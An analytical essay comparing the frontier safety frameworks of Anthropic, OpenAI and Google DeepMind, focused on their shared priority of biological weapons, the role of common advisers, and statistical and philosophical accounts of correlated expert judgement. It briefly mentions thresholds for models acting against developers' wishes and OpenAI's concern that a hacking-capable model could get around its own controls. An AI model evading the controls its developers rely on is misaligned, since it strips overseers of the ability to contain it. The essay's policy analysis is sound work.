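# Shared advisers, industry forums and the similar misuse priorities of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

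## Safety frameworks, misuse domains and the organisations involved

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, are three of the leading AI developers. They make the Claude, GPT and Gemini models respectively. Each publishes a frontier safety framework, a policy stating which severe risks it tests its "frontier" (most capable) models for and what it does when a model reaches a set level of capability. Although the three companies compete, they name nearly the same deliberate harms in these policies, and in 2025 all three gave biological weapons special attention.

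Frameworks cover only a small part of what can go wrong with AI. Anthropic (2023), in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, confined itself to events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and left misinformation, bias and privacy to other work. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry nonprofit through which leading developers share safety practice, later described the filter its members apply. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), frameworks suit risks with four features: the model adds danger beyond what existing tools such as search engines offer, the harm could be severe and widespread, a credible path leads to it, and it could strike at once or prove irreversible. An engineered pandemic passes that filter easily. Fraud and harassment, though far more common,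 mostly don't. So some of the overlap between the companies' lists may come from the filter, before anyone has given anyone advice about biology. (That only moves the puzzle back a step, of course, since the companies have the filter in common too.)

### How an if-then rule works

The central rule of a safety framework is conditional. Karnofsky (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, stated it as "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place", with deployment delayed if they are not.

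Suppose, for example, that OpenAI's testers find that a new model gives real help in making a biological weapon to somebody who has taken only an introductory undergraduate biology course. Under OpenAI's first framework (OpenAI, 2023), the model rates "high" for such weapons, on a scale of low, medium, high and critical. OpenAI may keep developing the model but must secure it in proportion to the danger of theft, and may not release it until safeguards bring the rating down to "medium". The company checks this by repeating the same tests with the safeguards in place.

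The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2024) set out how the company would decide which dangerous abilities to test for. It would identify the main paths by which a model could cause serious harm, then work out the minimal set of abilities the model would need to play its part. The company planned to test for those abilities at every sixfold increase in effective compute (roughly, training effort, counting better algorithms as well as more hardware) and after every three months of fine-tuning. It intended the tests to give warning while the model was still some way below the danger level. A model that triggered the warning would prompt a response plan with two parts. The first would protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who stole them could strip out the safeguards. The second would limit what users could get from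 the model by training it to refuse, filtering requests and monitoring for abuse. If neither was ready in time, Google DeepMind would put development or release on hold, or bring in extra protocols such as more precise tests.

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) stresses the advantage that companies can adopt a rule of this kind without agreeing on whether major AI risks are close. A company that lists biological weapons has promised to look for the danger, but need not believe that its current models pose it. Anthropic judged in 2023 that Claude 2 did not yet present a significant risk of catastrophe, OpenAI called its thresholds speculative, and Google DeepMind described its research as preliminary. The three companies' first lists were therefore mostly forecasts of where dangers would appear. Such forecasts rely on expert opinion, so a common adviser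 has more room to influence them than to influence a list of measured dangers.

### The terms

A misuse domain is a type of harm that people could deliberately cause with a model's help, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. The term excludes harm from a model acting against the wishes of the people who built or use it, though companies have drawn this line in different places. Google DeepMind's first framework treated models that could acquire resources and run copies of themselves as a misuse risk because bad actors might use them, whereas Anthropic treated "autonomy and replication" as a separate source of catastrophic risk.

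CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The four have never had equal weight in these policies, and much of what the companies agree on about CBRN concerns biology. OpenAI singled out biological and chemical threats because their material requirements are lighter. Google DeepMind at first set thresholds only for biology, though it was already testing its models on the other three and listed them as candidates for later inclusion.

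A capability threshold is a specified level of model ability that triggers further assessment or safeguards. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Anthropic uses its thresholds to determine which set of precautions, called an AI Safety Level, a model requires.

Most misuse thresholds rest on uplift, which is how much better a person does a task with the model than with other available resources. Measured uplift therefore depends on which resources are used for comparison. In 2023, Anthropic compared its models with search engines and textbooks but left out other companies' language models, so that it could not use a rival's dangerous product to excuse one of its own. The measured uplift was small when the first frameworks came out. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the evidence the following summer. Its *Common Elements of Frontier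 AI Safety Policies* (2024) concluded that language models could give detailed advice relevant to a biological weapon but were not substantially more helpful than a search engine.

Red-teaming is testing in which experts try to get a model to give harmful help or behave harmfully. A promise to do it is weak unless the results affect what the developer does. Anthropic promised not to deploy a model of the third safety level until thorough red-teaming had found no risk of catastrophe.

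None of the frameworks explicitly ranks dangers, so an outsider has to infer a company's order of priorities from what it tests and safeguards first.

### The first frameworks, July 2023 to May 2024

On 26 July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, pledging to identify best practices, build a public library of evaluations and set up secure channels for sharing information about risks (Anthropic, 2023). Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, called it vital that AI companies "align on common ground". The joint announcement does not mention biological weapons, and it mentions cyber threats only as a problem that AI might help to combat. The Forum gave the companies a standing place to coordinate before Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind had published a safety framework, but the announcement did not set out which kinds of misuse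 should come first.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It based the policy's AI Safety Levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials, with stricter precautions for more dangerous models. Level 2 covered the models of the time. Level 3 would apply to models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate on their own. Anthropic gave CBRN and cyber threats as examples of misuse and named biological weapons as its "first area of effort", with outside biosecurity experts to help it work out how an attack might happen. None of the early frameworks ranks misuse domains much more openly than this.

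METR, an outside group then called ARC Evals, had a large part in the design of Anthropic's policy. In its post introducing the policy, Anthropic (2023) credited the group with originating the broader idea of a responsible scaling policy and thanked it particularly for help with tests of autonomy. This acknowledgement documents METR's influence on the framework's structure and autonomy tests, but not on the choice of biology, which Anthropic had already begun to study in its own red-teaming.

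OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, which tracked cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI recognised other organisations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies and encouraged the rest of the industry to adopt similar approaches, so it certainly knew of Anthropic's policy. It added persuasion, up to models able to talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest, whereas Anthropic had left the related problem of misinformation outside its policy. OpenAI explained its categories as the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision.

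Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, with thresholds for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented the choice of domains as a finding of the company's initial research, and said that the framework followed the emerging approach of "Responsible Capability Scaling", which the British government had been promoting. Anthropic openly drew on the same approach, telling the government in its statement *Responsible Capability Scaling* that it had adopted its own policy because it believed in such protocols.

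The biological thresholds are also very similar. Google DeepMind wrote one for a model that significantly helps a non-expert to develop known biological threats and another for a model that significantly helps an expert to develop new ones. OpenAI's "high" level, which is five months older, covered nearly the same two cases in one threshold, and either was enough to meet it. Google DeepMind may have borrowed the two cases, but the similarity alone is weak evidence of that, because sorting attackers by skill is an obvious way to divide the problem and two teams could easily think of it independently.

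Four days later, on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea. The UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that the signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to define thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments as appropriate. They also promised, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. The commitments name no misuse domain, but the ministerial statement from the governments at Seoul, in the copy from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, recognises that a model able to give non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons could pose a severe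 risk. All three developers had already written biology into their frameworks by then, so the summit does not explain their choices, though it helped spread the format to other companies.

METR's August 2024 comparison of the three companies' frameworks found four threats in all of them: help with biological weapons, cyberattack, autonomous replication and automated AI research. All three companies have since revised their frameworks, and Google DeepMind (2025) added a further tier of capability levels in an update dated April 2026.

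### The organisations around the developers

Apart from the companies, five kinds of organisation recur in this history. In an industry forum, in this case the FMF, competing developers compare methods and try to agree on common practice. An external evaluator tests a developer's model or builds tests for it. METR, for instance, has evaluated models in partnership with both OpenAI and Anthropic, most recently Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and it also advises on safety policies. A biosecurity nonprofit works to prevent natural and deliberate pandemics and may write tests for AI models, as SecureBio did with its 322 questions on practical virology. A funder, often a philanthropic foundation, pays for research and testing, and so affects which dangers people have the time and money to study. A government institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, examines models for the state.

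These bodies are in regular contact. The UK Government's press release announcing the Seoul commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), carried statements of support from the FMF's executive director, METR's founder and executives of all three developers. It shows that the same few organisations were meeting over the same policies within a year of the first framework. It is poor evidence that they influenced each other's views, however, and Meta, Amazon and several Chinese experts also appear in it.

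### Three judgements or one

Agreement among three developers is stronger evidence that they are right if each reached its judgement independently. If three doctors each examine a patient, order their own tests and reach the same diagnosis, the patient has good reason to be more confident than after seeing only the first. If all three instead read the same blood test, the second and third opinions add much less, because a laboratory error would mislead everyone. For the AI companies, the shared source might be an evaluator, a group of biosecurity experts, a widely read study or a law. The companies might also follow one another's conclusions without weighing their own evidence (herding), or belong to a circle so close that people stop raising doubts (groupthink).

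An organisation can have produced a common priority only if it advised the companies before they settled on that priority and its advice was relevant to the choice, so contact alone isn't enough evidence. An organisation that arrived later may still have standardised the wording of thresholds or the tests behind them. The companies would then appear to agree more closely than they did at the start, even though none of them had changed its view of what matters.

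A common origin would not make the three companies' shared priority wrong. Three doctors who rely on the same blood test may all be right, because the test may be accurate. Similarly, if one small group of biosecurity experts persuaded all three companies that engineered pathogens are the gravest misuse of AI, the case for that view depends on the experts' reasons and evidence. The number of companies that accepted it would be little evidence for or against it.

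## How closely the three developers' priorities match

The three companies' misuse priorities look very similar in their early frameworks but overlap only partly in their later documents. All three set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, though at different points, and they disagree about whether cyberattack, nuclear weapons and manipulation need thresholds at all.

### The domains on each list

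Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, after a complete rewrite in February and three smaller revisions in the spring. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which continues the Google DeepMind framework of 2024, is version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is version 2, dated 15 April 2025. It is at least a year older than the other two, so some of the differences may reflect its age more than disagreement between the developers.

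OpenAI and Google DeepMind use the word "tracked" differently. OpenAI's Tracked Categories are the dangers it follows most closely. It measures them in every release its framework covers and prepares safeguards in advance. It also has Research Categories, for dangers it is still working out how to measure. At Google DeepMind, a Tracked Capability Level is a tier below the Critical Capability Levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe.

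| Domain | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Two thresholds: non-novel and novel weapons | Tracked Category, with High and Critical thresholds | One critical level and one lower tracked level, for all CBRN |
| Chemical weapons | Same thresholds as biological | Same category as biological; biology tests serve for both | Within CBRN |
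| Radiological and nuclear weapons | No threshold | Research Category | Within CBRN |
| Cyberattack | No threshold | Tracked Category, with High and Critical thresholds | One critical level |
| Persuasion or manipulation | No threshold | Removed in April 2025 | One critical level, marked "exploratory" |
| Automated AI research | One threshold | Tracked Category, with High and Critical thresholds | Two critical levels |
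| Models acting against their developers' wishes | One threshold, for high-stakes settings | Several Research Categories | One tracked level |

Biological and chemical weapons are the only misuse domain in which all three companies have a threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have one for cyberattack, but Anthropic doesn't. Anthropic gave cyber threats as an example of catastrophic misuse in 2023, but *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, its October 2024 announcement of version 2, set out two key thresholds, for CBRN weapons and automated AI research. The omission reflects Anthropic's priorities, because the policy covers only its main measures against the catastrophic risks "we prioritize most". It doesn't mean that the company ignores hacking. Anthropic and OpenAI both deal with some legal duties in separate documents, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's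 chief executive, Amodei (2026), names cyberattack alongside biological weapons as a way people could misuse AI.

OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons shows that a company's list of domains is a poor guide to what it fears. In April 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its main list to its research list without arguing that they would do less harm. A working nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge, fissile material and specialised equipment, and OpenAI concluded that nobody could fully study the danger outside a classified setting. It promised to consult the US government about it. A developer can therefore drop a very grave danger from its main list because it can't test for it, and the ability to test is part of the reason biology stays on.

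The companies agree more about the criteria a danger must meet. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, which is almost exactly the scale Anthropic chose in 2023. For its main list, OpenAI also requires that the danger be plausible, measurable, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate in its effects or impossible to remedy. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed these criteria, and that its own new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. OpenAI borrowed methods from its competitors, but when it applied them it ended up with a different list from Anthropic's.

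Automated AI research is also on all three lists, although it isn't a misuse domain in the sense used here, since the harm need not be deliberate. Anthropic and OpenAI set very different thresholds for it. Anthropic's includes a doubling of the pace of AI progress where automation is a plausible major cause. OpenAI's Critical threshold includes progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months, but its High threshold comes much earlier, when a model is as useful as giving every researcher a good mid-career engineering assistant. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says that the company based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

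### The biological thresholds in May 2025

The companies' biological thresholds are easiest to compare as of May 2025, when the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, printed them side by side. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief the Forum wrote after discussions with member companies and outside specialists, describes them as slight variations on one core threshold, which is whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The Forum reported full consensus only on the importance of measuring help to low-skilled people. The brief's appendix may make the companies look somewhat more alike than they were, because the Forum selected thresholds on which it saw agreement.

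| Element, May 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with "basic STEM backgrounds" | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | A "low-resourced actor" |
| How much help | "significantly assist" | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "significantly assist" |
| Help with what | "obtaining, producing, or deploying" CBRN weapons | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Using dual-use scientific protocols, with a substantial rise in ability to cause mass casualties |
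| Compared with what | Online resources of 2023 | Tools available in 2021 | No baseline in the printed wording |
| Higher tier | Help to moderately resourced state programmes | Help to experts with novel threats, or a model completing the work alone | None printed |

Anthropic and OpenAI describe almost the same person, somebody with a basic technical education and no specialised training. Google DeepMind instead describes someone with few resources. The two groups overlap, but a trained virologist working alone on very little money would fit only Google DeepMind's description, while a rich group without any scientists would fit only the other. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework referred to non-experts, but the company had moved away from that common wording by the time the Forum described a consensus around it.

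The companies' words for the amount of help match more closely than anything else in the table, but they commit the companies to very little because "significant" and "meaningful" have no agreed measure. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers must use their own judgement about how much help is too much, and that this makes their assessments hard to compare. Two companies could use the same word and still act at quite different levels of model ability.

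A developer that compares each new model with everything currently available, including last year's models, may find that each one adds only a little, even as the total help available to an attacker grows a great deal. Using a past year as the baseline avoids this problem. The Forum accepts that argument but worries that a fixed year may become too rigid as other tools improve. Anthropic specified a comparison between an attacker with full access to the model and one with the online resources of 2023, where both have funding, up to a year of time and no initial expertise.

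OpenAI's baseline is two years older than Anthropic's and predates ChatGPT, so in principle the same model should show more uplift at OpenAI. The size of the difference depends on how much the resources that appeared between 2021 and 2023 would have helped an attacker.

### What has changed since

Anthropic has since rewritten its lower threshold, which now covers only chemical and biological weapons and no longer states a baseline. The baseline of 2023 resources comes from the 2025 text. A small change of wording could also matter. In 2025 Anthropic wrote of help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" weapons, and it now writes of help to "create/obtain and deploy" them. Read literally, the older wording covered help at any one stage, while the newer wording requires help through to the attack itself.

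Google's version has moved further from the others. Google now asks whether a model would give "low to medium resourced actors" enough help, in attack scenarios it has worked out in advance, to add expected harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. Anthropic and OpenAI ask what a person could do with the model. Google's answer also depends partly on things outside the model, such as how many people would try and how many would fail.

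Suppose that a model guides a science graduate through producing a known pathogen but is no use at all for spreading it. By OpenAI's wording the model has reached High, because a novice can now create a known threat. By Anthropic's wording of 2025 it has probably crossed the threshold as well, and by Anthropic's wording of 2026 it probably hasn't. At Google the answer turns on how many such people the company expects to get past the remaining stages. (Real decisions rest on broad judgement of a lot of evidence, so fine distinctions like these may rarely settle a case. But they do show that the thresholds are not interchangeable.)

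The companies differ most in the second tier. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a tier above the common threshold, for help to people who are already capable. Anthropic added its tier in March 2025 for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. It later changed this to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of policy changes. Anthropic revised the wording again in May 2026. A model now crosses the threshold if it can replace scarce world-leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds, on a well-resourced team trying to develop a novel weapon. The weapon must be able to cause an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

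A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the most dangerous class recognised by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It also meets the threshold if it can be connected to laboratory equipment and carry out the entire engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention. Neither Anthropic nor Google has a biological threshold for a model working alone.

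Google has gone in the opposite direction. Its 2024 framework included a threshold for helping experts with new biological threats, but the current one has no separate expert tier. Google has instead added a tier below the main threshold, for CBRN attacks that would cause significant but not severe harm. This gives Google an extra reason to act before a model could help cause a catastrophe, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have an extra reason to act after that point.

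The consequences of reaching a threshold also differ. OpenAI would halt further development at Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. At its novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses, and to share the most worrying threat pathways with policymakers. It recommends considerably tighter security for the whole industry but doesn't promise to follow that recommendation on its own.

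### Inferring an order

The developers publish no ranking of the domains, and the order in which they list them is a poor guide to their priorities. Google lists CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation, which is also alphabetical order. Anthropic's policy puts chemical and biological weapons first, but its *Risk Report* (August 2026) opens with misalignment.

OpenAI explicitly prioritises tests for biological threats over chemical ones because biological threats could be more severe, and it uses the results as indicators for the whole category. Among misuse domains, Google sets a lower tier only for CBRN, though it may add more as its analysis develops. It says that defences against some CBRN threats are hard to build, but it expects automated defence and social adaptation to help against cyberattacks.

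Other details suggest that the developers do not simply put biology first. Google recommends the same level of security for models that reach its CBRN, cyber or manipulation threshold. OpenAI asks for more safeguards when a model is rated High in cybersecurity than when it is rated High in biology. For large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity, it requires safeguards against the model itself as well as against malicious users, reasoning that a model skilled at hacking could get around the controls OpenAI relies on for every other danger.

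A company's actions are better evidence of its priorities than the layout of its policy, and in 2025 all three companies acted on biological risks within about ten weeks. Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May, when it released Claude Opus 4. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as having High biological and chemical capability. In early August, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which spends longer reasoning, had reached its early-warning threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.

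These findings differed. Anthropic and OpenAI both acted as a precaution. Anthropic could not rule out that its model had crossed the threshold, and OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that its own had. Google's early warning means that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment, which is a weaker finding than that the model has already reached it. Still, all three companies took the possibility seriously before they had proof, as one would expect if they gave biology special weight.

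Alternatively, the first threshold to trigger safeguards may simply be the first that models approach. A company equally worried about biology and hacking would still have to act on biology first if its models could help a novice biologist before they could automate a serious cyberattack. The order would then reflect the models' capabilities and where each company had set its thresholds more than any company's priorities.

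How much the 2025 activations reveal about a developer's priorities therefore depends on what else could have triggered them. At Anthropic, hardly anything else could have, because CBRN was the only misuse domain with a threshold, so the sequence adds little to what the company's choice of thresholds already showed. But there is plenty of other evidence of Anthropic's priorities. Its 2023 policy put biological weapons first. In October 2024, it described plans for safeguards built particularly around CBRN misuse, including classifiers (separate models that screen requests and answers), well before it activated any of them.

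The emphasis has lasted. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* again used a biological capability as its example when explaining if-then commitments. In October 2026 Anthropic completed a project to make its internal search for ways around its safeguards at least as good as the combined efforts of participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find such weaknesses. The goal, set out in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, focused on classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic judged its success against bounties for the biological classifiers. The original precaution also looks better founded now, because *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's assessments, records that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, probably crossed the threshold for known weapons.

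OpenAI's activation is more informative by itself, because OpenAI had High thresholds for both biology and cybersecurity in July 2025 and biology came first. This is some evidence that OpenAI prioritized biology, but one event can't show whether OpenAI was more concerned about biology, set a lower threshold for it, or had models that were better at it.

The order in which a developer reports early warnings is best treated as weak evidence of its priorities. By that measure Google would put hacking ahead of biology, because it reported an early warning for cyberattack with Gemini 2.5 Pro before it reported one for CBRN with Deep Think. The case that Google puts biology first therefore has to rest on the extra CBRN tier and on the company's remarks about defence.

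### Persuasion and manipulation

The developers disagree most clearly about models that change what people believe or do. OpenAI had tracked persuasion since 2023 but dropped the category in April 2025. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation.

OpenAI said that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria, in particular its definition of severe harm. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards and state laws for identifying AI-generated content, both of which it supported. It dropped the framework's promise to test models against a persuasion threshold and to hold back those that crossed it without sufficient safeguards, but it continued to forbid the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying and to investigate influence operations.

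Google said it added the level because people could misuse a highly manipulative model in ways that lead to large-scale harm. It said the level grew out of its own research into how generative AI manipulates people. A model reaches the level if, over the course of its interactions with people, it can systematically and substantially change their beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, making severe harm more likely. Google calls the research "nascent" and the level exploratory, and warns that the level may change substantially.

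Google and OpenAI may not disagree much about the facts. Google says that manipulation would do harm more slowly than some other threats and that society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. OpenAI puts a danger on its main list only if the harm is immediate or cannot be remedied, so Google's observations would favour leaving manipulation out. Google keeps its threshold for manipulation but treats these points as a reason to avoid very costly security measures. The main disagreement is over whether a safety framework should cover severe harms that build up gradually, or only those that leave no time to respond.

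Copying doesn't easily explain this episode, since Google added the domain after OpenAI had publicly explained why it was removing it. But OpenAI's decision did bring it closer to Anthropic, which had left misinformation out of its policy from the start. The episode shows that at least one of the three was willing to differ from the others on a domain it considered exploratory, but not that any of them would do so on biology.

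### What the three have in common

The three companies do not fully match in the misuse domains they list, the thresholds they set or the order in which they rank the domains. Biological and chemical weapons are the only misuse domain on all three lists. All three biological thresholds involve substantial help to people who lack the skill or the means to make such weapons, but the companies differ over the baseline, how much of an attack the model must help with, and whether to add a tier above or below. Biology ranks first at Anthropic, probably at OpenAI and less certainly at Google, and the three have no common order after that. The influence of shared advisers might therefore help explain the prominence of biology and the focus on help to novices, but there is no common ranking to explain.

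## When agreement between developers counts as evidence

How much the three developers' agreement on biology counts as evidence depends on why they agree. Statisticians have methods for discounting overlapping opinions, and philosophers, economists and sociologists have studied how people and organisations come to share a view.

### Counting correlated judgements

Suppose that several equally accurate experts estimate the same quantity, and none of them is biased on average. If their errors are independent, many of them cancel out when somebody takes the average. If the errors are correlated, so that when one expert guesses too high the others probably do too, less cancels. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as a smaller number of independent ones. When every pair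 of experts has the same correlation, that smaller number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of experts and r is the correlation of their errors.

The formula for the effective number of sources comes from the variance of an average. If each expert's error has variance v, the average of n experts has an error variance of v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For m independent experts, it is v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of sources.

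With no correlation between them (r = 0), three developers count as three independent sources. They count as 1.5 at r = 0.5 and about 1.15 at r = 0.8. Adding developers at r = 0.8 would hardly help, since even a hundred would count as just under 1.25. In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) call it surprising that an extra expert who is correlated with the existing ones usually adds very little.

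Correlations near 0.8 are common between experts' judgements. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) cites studies that found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. It also describes thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who used the same five pieces of information to forecast how many pages the magazine would sell. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60, which makes the thirteen about as informative as 1.6 independent forecasters. Good experts agree partly because they are right, so the correlation between their errors is probably lower than the correlation between their judgements.

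Nobody can measure r for the three AI developers, because that would take many judgements with known outcomes. Each developer has made only a few judgements about priorities, and there are no known correct answers to check them against. The formula also applies to numerical estimates, whereas a priority is a choice among dangers. The figure of 1.15 therefore illustrates how quickly agreement can lose its value, but is not an estimate of what this agreement is worth.

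The causes of correlation matter more here than its exact size. In Broomell and Budescu's model, each expert takes a weighted average of the available cues (pieces of information), with some random error. Experts agree more when they weight the cues alike and when the cues themselves are correlated, and the correlation between cues is central. If two experts make no random errors and each relies on a single cue that the other ignores, their judgements are exactly as correlated as the two cues. Developers could therefore run entirely different biology tests and still make judgements that are far from independent, if the people who wrote the tests all started from the same idea of what an attacker needs.

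The model also implies that random error makes experts look more independent than they are. Some of the differences between the developers may come from noisy measurement, and an outsider shouldn't count those as signs of independent thought.

An outsider who wants more evidence would often learn more from a different kind of expert than from another good one of the same kind. Broomell and Budescu report the psychologist Robin Hogarth's result that adding experts who lower a group's average correlation is more valuable than adding those with the best individual records. A moderately skilled panel with its own evidence might therefore add more than a fourth leading AI company.

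### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' theorem suits a choice among dangers better than the averaging formula does. To take invented numbers, suppose each developer would put biology first with probability 0.6 if it deserved first place and 0.3 if it didn't. An outsider who starts at even odds would move to 2 to 1, or about 67%, after one developer chose biology, because that choice is twice as likely if biology deserves first place.

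If three developers choose biology independently, the outsider multiplies the ratios (2 × 2 × 2) and gets odds of 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%. If one developer chooses biology and the other two copy it automatically, their choices add no evidence and the probability stays at 67%.

Usually the outsider won't know which of these happened. Suppose there is a half chance that the three chose independently and a half chance that all of them followed one common source, which is exactly as reliable as a single developer. The probability that all three choose biology is then:

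- 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6³ = 0.408 if biology deserves first place
- 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3³ = 0.1635 if it doesn't

The ratio is about 2.5 to 1, which gives a probability of about 71%. That is much closer to the answer for pure copying than to the answer for independence, even though the two were equally likely at the start, because unanimity is itself a sign of a common source. With these numbers, developers following a common source would all choose biology 45% of the time, and independent developers only about 12% of the time. Seeing them agree should therefore raise the outsider's probability of a common source from 50% to about 79%. Even a 10% initial chance of a common source would lower the answer from 89% to 82%.

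The quality of the common source can matter more than any of this. Suppose the source is a very good panel of biologists, who would put biology first with probability 0.9 if it deserved first place and 0.1 if it didn't. Agreement among three developers who copied the panel blindly would then justify 90% confidence, slightly more than agreement among three independent developers of the original quality.

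(Independence has a precise meaning in these calculations. Once the outsider knows whether biology deserves first place, learning one developer's choice should give no further help in predicting another's. Developers can fail this condition without ever speaking to each other. If biology is simply easier to test for than nuclear weapons, for instance, all of them may overrate it for that reason.)

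### Whether followers add anything

Philosophers disagree about how far a layperson should discount experts who depend on one another. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing from the followers' agreement, because they would have agreed with him whether he was right or wrong. Goldman concludes that comparing the number of experts on each side is a poor way to choose between rival experts when those experts are not independent.

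Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the majority of experts is often a bad idea but denies that non-independent opinions are worthless in general. He argues that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and that Goldman's examples are unconvincing. Jennifer Lackey similarly argues in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013) that people who take a belief from somebody else can still add support to it if they have used their own judgement about whether to trust the source.

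The disagreement narrows when we ask how readily a follower would have refused the advice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an adviser says biology should come first, and that this alone justifies an outsider in being 67% confident that the advice is right. A developer checks the advice, and would accept it 90% of the time if it were right and 60% of the time if it were wrong. Its acceptance is 1.5 times as likely if the advice is right, which raises the outsider's confidence to 75%. If three developers each checked separately and accepted the advice, confidence would rise to 87%, nearly as high as with three independent judgements in the earlier example. Goldman's followers would always accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong, so their agreement adds no evidence.

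A developer that asks its own virologists to look for flaws in an adviser's argument may add a good deal of evidence, even if it ends up agreeing, but one that copies a threshold from a competitor's policy adds very little. A table of published thresholds would not show which of these a developer had done.

### Shared evidence

Developers' opinions can be dependent even if no developer copied another. They may have read the same studies of past biological attacks, or found similar results when they tested their own models. *Combining Overlapping Information* treats this as a separate problem, in which experts' opinions are dependent because they share information.

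If the developers share a priority because they share evidence, each should be able to state that evidence and explain why it justifies ranking biological misuse above cyberattack or manipulation. Outsiders who examine the same evidence should tend to agree. New evidence should also move the developers' priorities in the same direction, though perhaps not at the same speed.

Three careful readers are less likely than one to misread a study, though a mistake in the study itself would mislead them all.

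### Herding

Herding can be rational for each person and still lead the whole group to the wrong answer. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) illustrates this with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that the odds of being the better restaurant slightly favour A, at 51% to 49%. Each of a hundred people also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person sees this, reasons that the two tips cancel out, and chooses A because the general odds favour it. The people behind her can't infer her tip from her choice, so they face the same decision she did. All one hundred eat at A, although the tips taken together make it almost certain that B is better.

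Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, modelled how quickly people start copying earlier choices regardless of their own information. In their simplest model, people decide one at a time whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal that is right with probability p, and sees earlier choices but not earlier signals. Someone whose signal conflicts with a single earlier choice tosses a coin. Once the first two people have made the same choice, the third makes it too, whatever her own signal, and so does everyone after her.

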